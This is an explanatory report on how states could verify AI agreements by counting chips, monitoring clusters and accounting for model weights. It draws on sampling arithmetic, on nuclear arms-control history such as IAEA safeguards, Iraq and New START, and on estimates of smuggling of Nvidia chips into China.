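# Verifying AI chips, computing clusters and model weights, and stating confidence for each category

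## What has to be verified and what a confidence figure means

Verification means checking another party's claims. Arms inspectors have done this for decades with missiles and uranium, but for artificial intelligence it is still mostly a plan. The motive is that a government that limits or slows AI development at home wants to know that rival governments are doing the same. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, describes the aim as the ability to attest to claims about how others build and use AI systems without exposing the systems' secrets.

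Suppose such a limit exists, and a verifier (the state or body that does the checking) tells a government that another state complies "with high confidence". The government needs to know what that phrase covers. Inspectors may have visited every data center that state reported and found the right number of chips in each, but know far less about what those chips computed last month and nothing about unreported sites. "High confidence" could
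 refer to all three or only to the chip counts at reported sites.

### Chips, clusters and weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known is Nvidia's H100. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. A cluster is a large group of these chips connected to work together, usually in one data center. Developers use clusters for training, the long computation that produces an AI model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to get answers. Both use computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has that file has the model.

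Chips are relatively easy to inspect because each one is a physical object with a serial number, it can be in only one place, and few companies can make it. According to the UN board, a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Weights have none of these properties. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that once a large training run has produced a forbidden model, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Even if the training was very expensive, a copy costs only about as much as the disk that stores it. An inspector who finds all 10,000 chips that a party reported therefore knows that those chips are not somewhere else, but finding the one reported copy of a model does not show whether a second copy exists.

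Clusters fall somewhere between chips and model weights. A large cluster's building and power supply are hard to hide, but Shavit notes that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one look alike from outside, because the hardware is the same and only the code and data differ. A verifier therefore has to assess both the site and its use, and the evidence for one may be much better than for the other.

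### Four claims to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed breakdown of the problem. In its scheme, organizations that own or use large amounts of AI computing power must confidentially declare their clusters and what they did with them. The verifier then checks that the declarations are correct, meaning that what was declared is true, and complete, meaning that everything that should have been declared was. Baker and colleagues adapted the scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses. The two terms also come from the IAEA, which set out in 1993 to verify completeness as well as correctness after inspectors discovered undeclared material in some states.

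Baker and colleagues split the work into four subgoals.

| Subgoal | Example of a violation | Category concerned | Type of question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A: declared uses are accurate | A company reports training one model and trains another | Use of clusters, with weights as evidence | Correctness |
| 1B: declared uses have the required properties | An honestly reported model lacks a mandatory safety test | Model weights, data and code | Compliance of a correct declaration |
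| 2A: known clusters have no hidden uses | A declared data center runs an unreported training job | Use of clusters | Completeness |
| 2B: no hidden clusters exist | Chips sit in an unreported building, or in an unreported part of a known one | Chips and cluster sites | Completeness |

If all four claims hold, it follows that no large-scale use of AI computing power broke the rules, because every such use was declared and compliant. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They deliberately leave smaller activity outside the scheme, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

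Because of that choice, the four subgoals account for computing power but do not establish whether declarations about weights are complete. The inspected party declares its weights and the verifier tests them, but a secret copy of a model on a drive in a safe violates none of the subgoals until someone runs it at scale. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring built into chips, or devices that read the traffic between them, might one day show that a model had stayed inside approved hardware.

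*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping newly made chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. This division shows more clearly than the four subgoals that if a verifier tracked every new chip from the factory onward, it would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

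Individual techniques usually serve only some of these purposes. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data center, so that an inspected party can later show that its declared work explains the traffic. The method addresses subgoals 1A and 2A, but the paper puts hidden clusters out of scope. Even a verifier who applied the method perfectly at one site would not learn whether a second, hidden site existed.

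### How many checks are enough

Nobody can inspect every chip in a large country every month, so most proposals rely on random samples. The arithmetic is old and general. Let a fraction *p* of the items on a list be false, and let the verifier draw *n* items at random, with a test that recognizes every false item it meets. One draw misses with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* draws miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

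1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the items are false, 299 random checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If 0.1 percent are false, the same chance requires 2,995 checks. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance requires about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of items that are false.

The 299 checks give almost the same confidence for a list of 100,000 chips as for a list of ten million. But the 1 percent that might go undetected is 1,000 chips on the first list and 100,000 on the second, and what a cheater could build depends on the number of chips. A verifier who quotes a percentage of the list ought to say how many chips that is.

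Shavit applied this reasoning to AI training. In his design, software on each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, at random moments. Inspectors later pick chips at random, match the serial number, read the saved fingerprints and look for tampering. One incriminating chip is enough. The fraction *p* becomes

*p* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*f T*ₘ))

Here *H* is the computation in the forbidden run, *a* is the computation one chip does per day, *T* is the length of the run in days and *C* is the number of chips the inspected party owns. The left-hand factor is therefore the share of the party's chips that took part in the run. The right-hand factor is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint, given *f* fingerprints a day over a monitoring period of *T*ₘ days.

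A training run of about 10^25 FLOP spread over a year would occupy 314 H100s. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, that is about 0.31 percent of them. With one fingerprint every ten days on average and a 30-day period, 95 percent of the chips used in the run hold evidence, so *p* is just under 0.3 percent. Shavit's table gives 771 inspections a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. For an owner with ten million chips, it gives about 77,000, because the same run uses a share of the chips that is a hundred times smaller. If a government split the run among several firms, inspectors would have to treat the firms' chips as one pool, which would require more checks.

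The verifier samples from a list of chips that the state declares. If the state declares 100,000 chips and owns 120,000, the verifier can inspect every chip on the list without finding the other 20,000. A result of "95 percent" for the list therefore does not cover chips the state left off it. For this reason, Shavit's design depends on tracking who owns each chip from the factory onward. It also allows some chips to stay exempt from monitoring, since the same hardware is used for climate modeling and other unrelated work. While those exemptions last, the guarantee covers only the chips that the inspected party lets the verifier monitor.

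A verifier can instead sample from a list that the inspected party did not write, such as buildings with a suspicious electricity load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the load of 100 H100s. If there were 30,000 sites and one hidden cluster, inspectors would have to visit 28,500 sites at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Searches for hidden clusters therefore rely on leads and intelligence, which makes their success rate much harder to calculate.

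### Size, deadline and false alarms

The detection probability is the chance of finding a violation of a stated size within a stated time. Without that size and time, the figure is nearly meaningless.

The size is the threshold quantity, the smallest violation that the system is designed to catch. Proposals for AI set very different thresholds. Among the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four forbid training runs above a limit on total computation, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. One of the proposals would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, while Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands. On a list of one million chips, finding a falsification of 1 percent takes 299 checks, as above, but finding a falsification of 16 chips takes about 187,000 by the same formula. Shavit calculates detection only for runs at least twice the nominal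 limit, because evidence from the permitted first part of a run does not show a violation when the developer might have stopped there. A verifier can compensate by setting the working limit at half the real one.

The deadline is how soon the verifier must find a violation for the finding to be useful. Shavit's figures are based on detection within 30 days after a run ends. For a hidden stock of chips, a month's delay may do little harm, since the chips will still be there. For weights, it could defeat the purpose of verification, because a finished model can be copied to a hundred drives the same day. Shavit proposes looking for runs at a fraction of the forbidden size, so that inspectors can intervene before the model exists.

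Every test also has false alarms, results that point to a violation where there is none. The sampling formula applies to these too. If a test wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant chips, 299 checks in a fully compliant state have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The verifier needs a second, better test for flagged items, or it will quickly lose credibility. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to ambiguous findings, which begin with a request for clarification and can end with a temporary halt to a cluster or a partial penalty.

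### What remains unseen, and how sure anyone is

The monitoring gap is how much of a category exists or operates outside the verifier's view. It can only be estimated, and the estimate needs a range. Public records allow a first estimate for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million are not all hidden, since many belong to smaller known firms, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million would remain unexplained after a fuller effort. Smuggling, which has been estimated separately, accounts for part of the uncertainty. These figures reflect what outsiders know. A verifier under an agreement with compulsory declarations would start from a better position, but might face a party with more reason to conceal. The same subtraction is impossible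 for weights, because there is no production total.

The word "confidence" can mislead because people use it for at least three things. The first is the detection probability just described. The second is how likely a conclusion is to be true, as when Baker and colleagues say that a verifier might accept 90 percent credence that a claim is true. The third is how good the evidence is, regardless of which conclusion it supports.

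The same detection probability can lead to different conclusions about compliance. Suppose 299 checks find no fault. A verifier who began with even odds that the inspected party had falsified 1 percent of its list should now put the chance at about 5 percent. One who began 90 percent sure of this falsification should still put it at about 31 percent. The inspections and the detection probability were the same in both cases. Turning a detection probability into a statement about compliance requires a prior opinion about the inspected party, and a report that leaves out that opinion hides an assumption behind its conclusion.

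American intelligence agencies are required to separate the second meaning from the third. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties words for likelihood to percentages, so that "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. It reserves "confidence" for the analyst's view of the basis for a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was among those that used confidence language without explaining it, and the 2007 standards required analysts to state the basis for their confidence.

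In the following sections, confidence also refers to the strength of the evidence. A verifier could say that falsification of 1 percent of the declared chip list is very unlikely, and add separately that its confidence is high because inspectors drew the sample themselves. It might also judge a violation at undeclared sites in the same country unlikely, but with low confidence because it had little evidence. Few writers on AI have directly argued whether a verifier should publish likelihood and confidence separately or merge them into one statement.

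### What exists in December 2026

No international agreement now in force gives states a way to verify each other's AI chips, clusters or weights. The Council of Europe's framework convention, arguably the first binding treaty on AI, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it has not taken effect. It requires five ratifications, and only the European Union had deposited one by September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis.

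The United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for AI-related incidents, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November their presidents reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

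The measures now in force are one-sided or domestic. US export controls restrict which chips China can buy. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese customers can get under license, and in mid-November Washington tightened the rules on renting chips in overseas data centers. China has made no commitments that an inspector could check.

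In the United States, the main instrument is disclosure by companies. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and lets government bodies verify their claims. At the federal level, six companies signed a White House accord in September that includes outside audits of their safety controls. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and does not name the auditors or a detailed standard for them to apply.

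The rest consists of proposals and engineering work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can reach agreements. For verification built into the chips, the UN board found that expert estimates of the time and money needed ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

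## What arms control shows about confidence by category

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of inspectors telling governments how sure they are. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counted over 50 years of international monitoring and more than a dozen agreements with verification requirements, which he sorted into three groups. Under nonproliferation treaties, nearly all states commit not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects those states. Under arms limitation treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) capped their own missiles, bombers or warheads and monitored each other. Test bans rely mostly on sensors that detect distant explosions.

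### Thresholds, deadlines and detection rates

For each kind of nuclear material, the IAEA sets a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. The quantities and times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms. The goals for how soon inspectors should notice a diversion, meaning the removal of material from peaceful use, come from the 2001 edition.

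| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

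The threshold for natural uranium is over a thousand times higher by weight than the one for plutonium, because natural uranium needs much more work before it can be used in a bomb. The deadlines for detecting a loss also depend roughly on how much work the material needs. A state that already had plutonium metal could shape it into bomb parts in under two weeks, but inspectors aimed to notice the loss within a month. Baker reports that critics find the deadlines outdated because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than older ones.

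The 2001 glossary also gave figures for the probability of detection, but only for checks of the material accounts. It defined "high" as 90 percent and "low" as 20 percent. Planners usually set the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kilograms. If the thief empties four cans, inspectors must check about 440 at random, without repeats, to have that chance of finding at least one of the four. The check can be crude, because an empty can is easy to spot. If the thief instead takes 200 grams from each of 40 cans, a random sample of about 55 is enough, as long as the instrument can detect a 10 percent shortfall. According to Baker, IAEA inspectors plan for both kinds of theft by making quick, rough measurements of many containers and using more sensitive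 methods on a random sample.

As with chips, a smaller threshold means many more checks. Some critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the official quantity. If 2 kilograms of plutonium were enough, someone could get it by emptying a single can, and the inspectors would have to check 900 of the 1,000 cans to keep their 90 percent chance of finding the empty one.

### Iraq before 1991

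All of these numbers apply to material that a state has declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard arrangement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the accounts. Meanwhile, it came close to building a weapon in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings that inspectors visited. The inspections did not expose the program, and governments learned of it only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

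The accounting may have worked as designed throughout. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq went around the safeguards, and Iran, Libya and Syria also pursued weapons through secret facilities while under comprehensive agreements. The IAEA also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. A 90 percent chance of catching diversion at declared sites probably helped push cheaters toward undeclared ones. If so, the record at declared sites is clean partly because cheating was harder to detect elsewhere. Anyone who took that record as evidence about a whole country would have been badly wrong about Iraq.

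The negotiators of the early 1970s had left this gap more or less knowingly. According to the historians' explanations Baker collects, they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought a self-contained fuel cycle was too difficult for most states, saw no good method for finding hidden facilities, and considered far-reaching inspections politically impossible. Intelligence agencies then failed to find Iraq's secret plants.

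Checks on declared material can sometimes reveal what a state has left out. When inspectors first examined North Korea's declaration, physical evidence showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed, so they could detect the omission without first finding a hidden building. Checks of Iraq's accounts did not reveal a similar discrepancy.

The main remedy was the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement whose template the IAEA adopted in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask for access to nearly any location and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. But they still need to know where to go, and according to Baker, the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies for this. He reports that it has no independent process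 for finding hidden sites that compares with its work at declared ones. There is no 90 percent figure for undeclared facilities, even under the strongest agreements.

### Conclusions that change with the evidence

The IAEA deals with this difference by varying what its annual conclusions cover. It tells governments that absolute assurance is impossible. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, it separately tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. It can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities, only where an Additional Protocol is in force and evaluators have found no sign of any of these.

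The IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force in 2024. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only declared material. It words its conclusions differently for states with other kinds of agreement, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

| Type of state | What the IAEA said stayed in peaceful use in 2024 |
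| --- | --- |
| Both agreements, evaluation complete (75 states) | All nuclear material |
| Both agreements, evaluation unfinished (61 states) | Declared nuclear material |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, which accept safeguards on particular items | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards |
| China, France, Russia, the UK and the US, which volunteer some facilities | Material under safeguards in selected facilities, apart from permitted withdrawals |

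None of these sentences contains a percentage. The IAEA shows how sure it is by what it includes in each sentence. The Indian one, for example, makes no claim about Indian reactors outside the safeguards. When a state has excellent accounts but an unresolved question about hidden sites, the IAEA draws a conclusion about the declared material and leaves the question about hidden sites open, rather than averaging the two.

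The evaluation can stay open for a long time. It was unfinished for 62 of 131 states in 2019 and for 60 of 132 in 2021, according to figures Baker cites. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, the EU put the number at 63. Most of these states are presumably hiding nothing, but the IAEA has not finished checking and prefers to say so.

The broader conclusion rests on finding no indications of hidden activity, which is stronger evidence where inspectors have searched hard than where they have barely looked, but the IAEA publishes the same sentence in both cases. Once it has drawn this conclusion, the agency can inspect the state's declared facilities less often and accept a lower detection probability there, reasoning that diverted material would have no secret plant to go to. An error about hidden sites would then weaken the checks on declared ones as well.

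Verified findings also go out of date. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped verification in Iran when military attacks on the country began on June 13, 2025. What inspectors had already established remained true as of that date. But the IAEA aims to check the most sensitive material about once a month, and by that standard its verified account was out of date within weeks.

### What can be seen, and whether it is good enough

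The word "verifiable" often covers two separate judgements. Intelligence analysts can make the monitoring judgement, which is how well a country's satellites, sensors and inspectors can observe a particular activity. Politicians must make the verification judgement, which is whether that monitoring is good enough, given the harm an undetected violation could do and the value of the agreement. The best-known American standard for verification comes from Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator under President Reagan, who said the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

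A dispute in early 1963 was almost entirely about the second question. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements rather than the work of technical experts. Each government weighed how much uncertainty it could accept against the chance that inspectors would spy.

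A hypothetical example shows why seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose that 30 ambiguous tremors occur in a year, that one is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 10 percent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 23 percent chance. If the Soviet Union instead carried out five secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 43 percent with three visits and 76 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. But whether seven visits are enough also depends on how many secret tests it would take to matter and how much a government fears being caught even once, and seismologists have no special knowledge of either.

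The negotiators also disagreed on other points, including how inspections would work, and never settled their differences. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. In effect, they split the ban by category and kept the parts that each side could check from a distance. Better sensors have since reduced the uncertainty. An international network designed for 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

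In October 1979, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence assessed, provision by provision, how well American agencies could monitor SALT II, a treaty then before the Senate that would cap long-range missiles and bombers. It found that they could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or moderately high confidence. Limits on the characteristics of weapons, such as restrictions on modifying a missile, were harder to monitor, and for some provisions confidence was low. Senators could therefore see which provisions were hard to monitor and ask whether cheating on them would matter. The Senate never voted on SALT II, so this case does not show how such assessments would have affected the vote.

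For New START, the 2010 treaty limiting deployed American and Russian warheads to 1,550 each, the intelligence agencies' detailed estimate stayed classified, and the public mostly heard overall conclusions. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by cheating, partly because of the treaty's verification measures and partly because American forces could survive a surprise. Senator Kit Bond, vice chairman of the intelligence committee, said that the United States could not reliably verify the warhead limit. Both statements could be true, because Bond was talking about how well the United States could monitor one provision, and Gates about whether any cheating it missed would change the military balance. The Senate approved the treaty that December, and it expired in February 2026.

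The 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty shows even more clearly that the likelihood of compliance is separate from the ability to verify it. The treaty had no verification measures of its own and relied on those of an older treaty, START I. Baker reports that American intelligence agencies could not confidently verify Russian compliance beyond the period when the two treaties overlapped, but still expected Russia to comply because keeping a larger arsenal was expensive. A single rating of "high" or "low" assurance would have misled readers about either the quality of the monitoring or the likelihood of compliance.

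### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker concludes, with conditions, that this history gives grounds for thinking that states could verify an AI agreement. The conclusion covers only rules on training that uses thousands of specialized chips.

It starts with the track record of three groups of treaties. In each group, the strongest system that states widely adopted has had no known major failure. For nonproliferation, this is the comprehensive safeguards agreement combined with the Additional Protocol. For arms limitation, it is the inspections under New START, START I and the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, as in Iraq.

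Baker asks whether AI would worsen the objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations. Secrecy is the most obvious objection, yet nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design. Another objection is cost. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same or less. The remaining obstacle is the lack of legal authority and precedent. The history suggests starting small, since the IAEA began with research reactors alone and took decades to reach undeclared sites.

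The optimism depends on two conditions, neither of which is met today. Engineers must develop chip inspection methods that are secure, affordable and protective of private data, and governments must set up an incomplete first system with enough legal flexibility to close its gaps later. The second condition is a lesson from Iraq, because closing the gap in that case required a new agreement with each state, and many states have never signed one.

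It is unclear how much confidence the track record supports. Baker acknowledges that the strongest systems have faced very few known attempts to cheat. The Additional Protocol has one serious case, Iran, where environmental samples from three suspected sites contained uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. The inspection treaties between Washington and Moscow also have one, a Russian missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty. Even if both detections came from a single system, they would be weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a system that catches only 22 percent of violations would still catch two out of two about one time in twenty. The count also omits any undiscovered violations. The evidence is better for the sensor network that detects nuclear tests, because North Korea announced its tests and outsiders could compare the announcements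 with the detections. The network detected all six tests, which by the same calculation would be unlikely if its detection rate for tests of that size were much below 61 percent.

The history of arms control shows that rival states can agree to intrusive inspections and keep them going for years. It is much weaker evidence for any particular detection probability, especially for hidden activity.

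### Two models that AI writers mix

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that people who work on AI use two kinds of nuclear verification interchangeably, though they differ in purpose. IAEA safeguards are applied within a state to establish that its civilian nuclear program is in fact civilian. In arms control, states agree on limits and then judge whether the other side's behavior is consistent with them. Arms control verification has no general form, and can be as intrusive as the INF Treaty's inspections or consist entirely of remote sensors.

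The IAEA applies common standards to many states and reports to all its members, so it needs standard wording for its conclusions. A party to a bilateral treaty draws its own conclusions, using intelligence it may never publish, and can tolerate more uncertainty about some provisions than others. Gates could count the resilience of American forces in favor of New START, but the IAEA has no such option when it reports on Iran.

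An agreement between the United States and China to limit training runs would share features with both arms control and safeguards. The parties would be rivals watching each other, as in arms control, but they would be monitoring commercial data centers with mostly legitimate uses, as in safeguards. A joint inspectorate could count the chips in declared buildings and publish the result in standard language. Each government would probably still rely on its own spies and satellites to look for undeclared buildings, so the inspectorate and a government could reach different conclusions about the same country.

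Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and they warn against planning around the worst case. The 1963 negotiations partly fit their view of the obstacles. The choice between three and seven inspections was political, but better seismographs would have left much less to decide.

### Where the analogy breaks

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite this case to point out that arms control rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat against an objective standard. They see no equivalent that could detect harmful behavior in an AI system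 before it happens.

This matters least for chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The counterpart to the itemized list of nuclear material that every facility submits is a confidential list of the chips, processors and networking equipment in a data center. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists, but nothing about the hardware prevents it. Serial numbers already help inspectors track missiles and reactor fuel assemblies. The later sections on chips cover whether the rest of nuclear accounting also applies to them.

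Hidden AI clusters are harder to detect than hidden enrichment plants in one respect. Enriching uranium releases distinctive particles, which is how inspectors caught Iran, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. Data centers use a lot of electricity and give off heat, but so do many other buildings.

Baker finds no nuclear precedent for verifying how a known cluster is used, because arms inspectors never had to judge a violation from software or the workings of a computer. A computing threshold is also less stable than a nuclear one. Eight kilograms of plutonium has much the same explosive potential today as in 1970. But as War on the Rocks notes, better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of computing power can produce, so a limit on computation could lose its meaning while every party obeys it. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction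 would make violations smaller and harder to find.

Model weights have the least in common with anything the IAEA safeguards. The 90 percent detection probability comes from looking for shortages, such as a can that weighs less after someone removes plutonium, but copying a file of weights creates no shortage. The idea of a significant quantity also makes little sense for weights, because one copy is enough and a second adds no new capability. Conversion time gives little warning, since whoever steals a finished model can run it as soon as they have suitable hardware. The file also gives off no radiation and leaves no dust for inspectors to sample.

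An inspectorate could still honestly state a conclusion about model weights, similar to the IAEA's conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan. It would cover only the copies that inspectors were shown.

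## Counting chips from trade, court and production records

Outsiders cannot demand a list of every AI chip in a country, as an inspectorate with legal powers could, so they have to estimate the number from company sales, customs records and prosecutors' findings. Most of this work concerns China, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022 and wants to know how many still get through. China's stock consists of the chips it bought legally, those smugglers brought in and those its own factories made, minus any that owners have since scrapped or sent abroad.

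### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It takes Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. If one model brought in $10 billion, the estimate would be 400,000 chips at $25,000 each, or about 333,000 at $30,000.

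The prices come from press reports and analysts, who often don't say whether a figure covers only the chip or also a share of the server. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. This allows a rare check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

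Those errors, of about 8 and 15 percent, are small for an outside estimate based on revenue. But the Blackwell error alone is 460,000 chips, about as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. Bookkeeping can cause errors of a similar size. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips from a leftover category. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. With errors this large, nobody can find the smuggled chips by subtracting known owners' chips from known sales.

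The records are better for legal sales to China, partly because Nvidia designed weaker chips just for that market. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated legal imports at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from chips sold before October 2022, when Chinese customers could still buy the same models as everyone else.

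### What customs records add

When goods cross a border, both countries normally record them, and a mismatch can point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole difference were AI servers, at the prices in the largest smuggling prosecution, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips. However, customs categories do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and some of these chips may also appear in court cases.

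Searching for records that name a restricted chip gives much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 such chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. A single American prosecution concerns servers worth almost 200 times as much as those shipments. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low, since it includes only chips that the documents name. The documents can also be unreliable. Some high-value shipments had suspiciously round values and no recorded weight or insurance cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

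### From known cases to undetected ones

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. These figures exclude chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which is generally legal.

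Epoch AI combined two estimates. One is based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and starts from twelve alleged cases in indictments and news investigations. The other is based on the market for those chips inside China.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
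| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

This total is the source of the claim that documented diversions come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of it, and neither is settled. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. Epoch AI modeled the diverted amount as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in an audit. Epoch AI modeled the number diverted as anywhere from zero to 50,000.

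A rough calculation shows how Epoch AI gets from these cases to a total. The middle of the Supermicro range is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, and the middle of the Megaspeed range is about 55,000. Adding the smaller cases makes about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that roughly 80 percent of what reporters and prosecutors allege is accurate, which leaves about 153,000. It also assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, and 153,000 divided by 0.25 is about 610,000. The full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input, and its median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents diverted.

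The estimate depends far more on the share of smuggling that has been discovered than on any other assumption. If that share were 80 percent, the rough calculation would give about 190,000 chips, and if it were 10 percent, about 1.5 million. The full simulation has a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so this one assumption could account for nearly all of the range.

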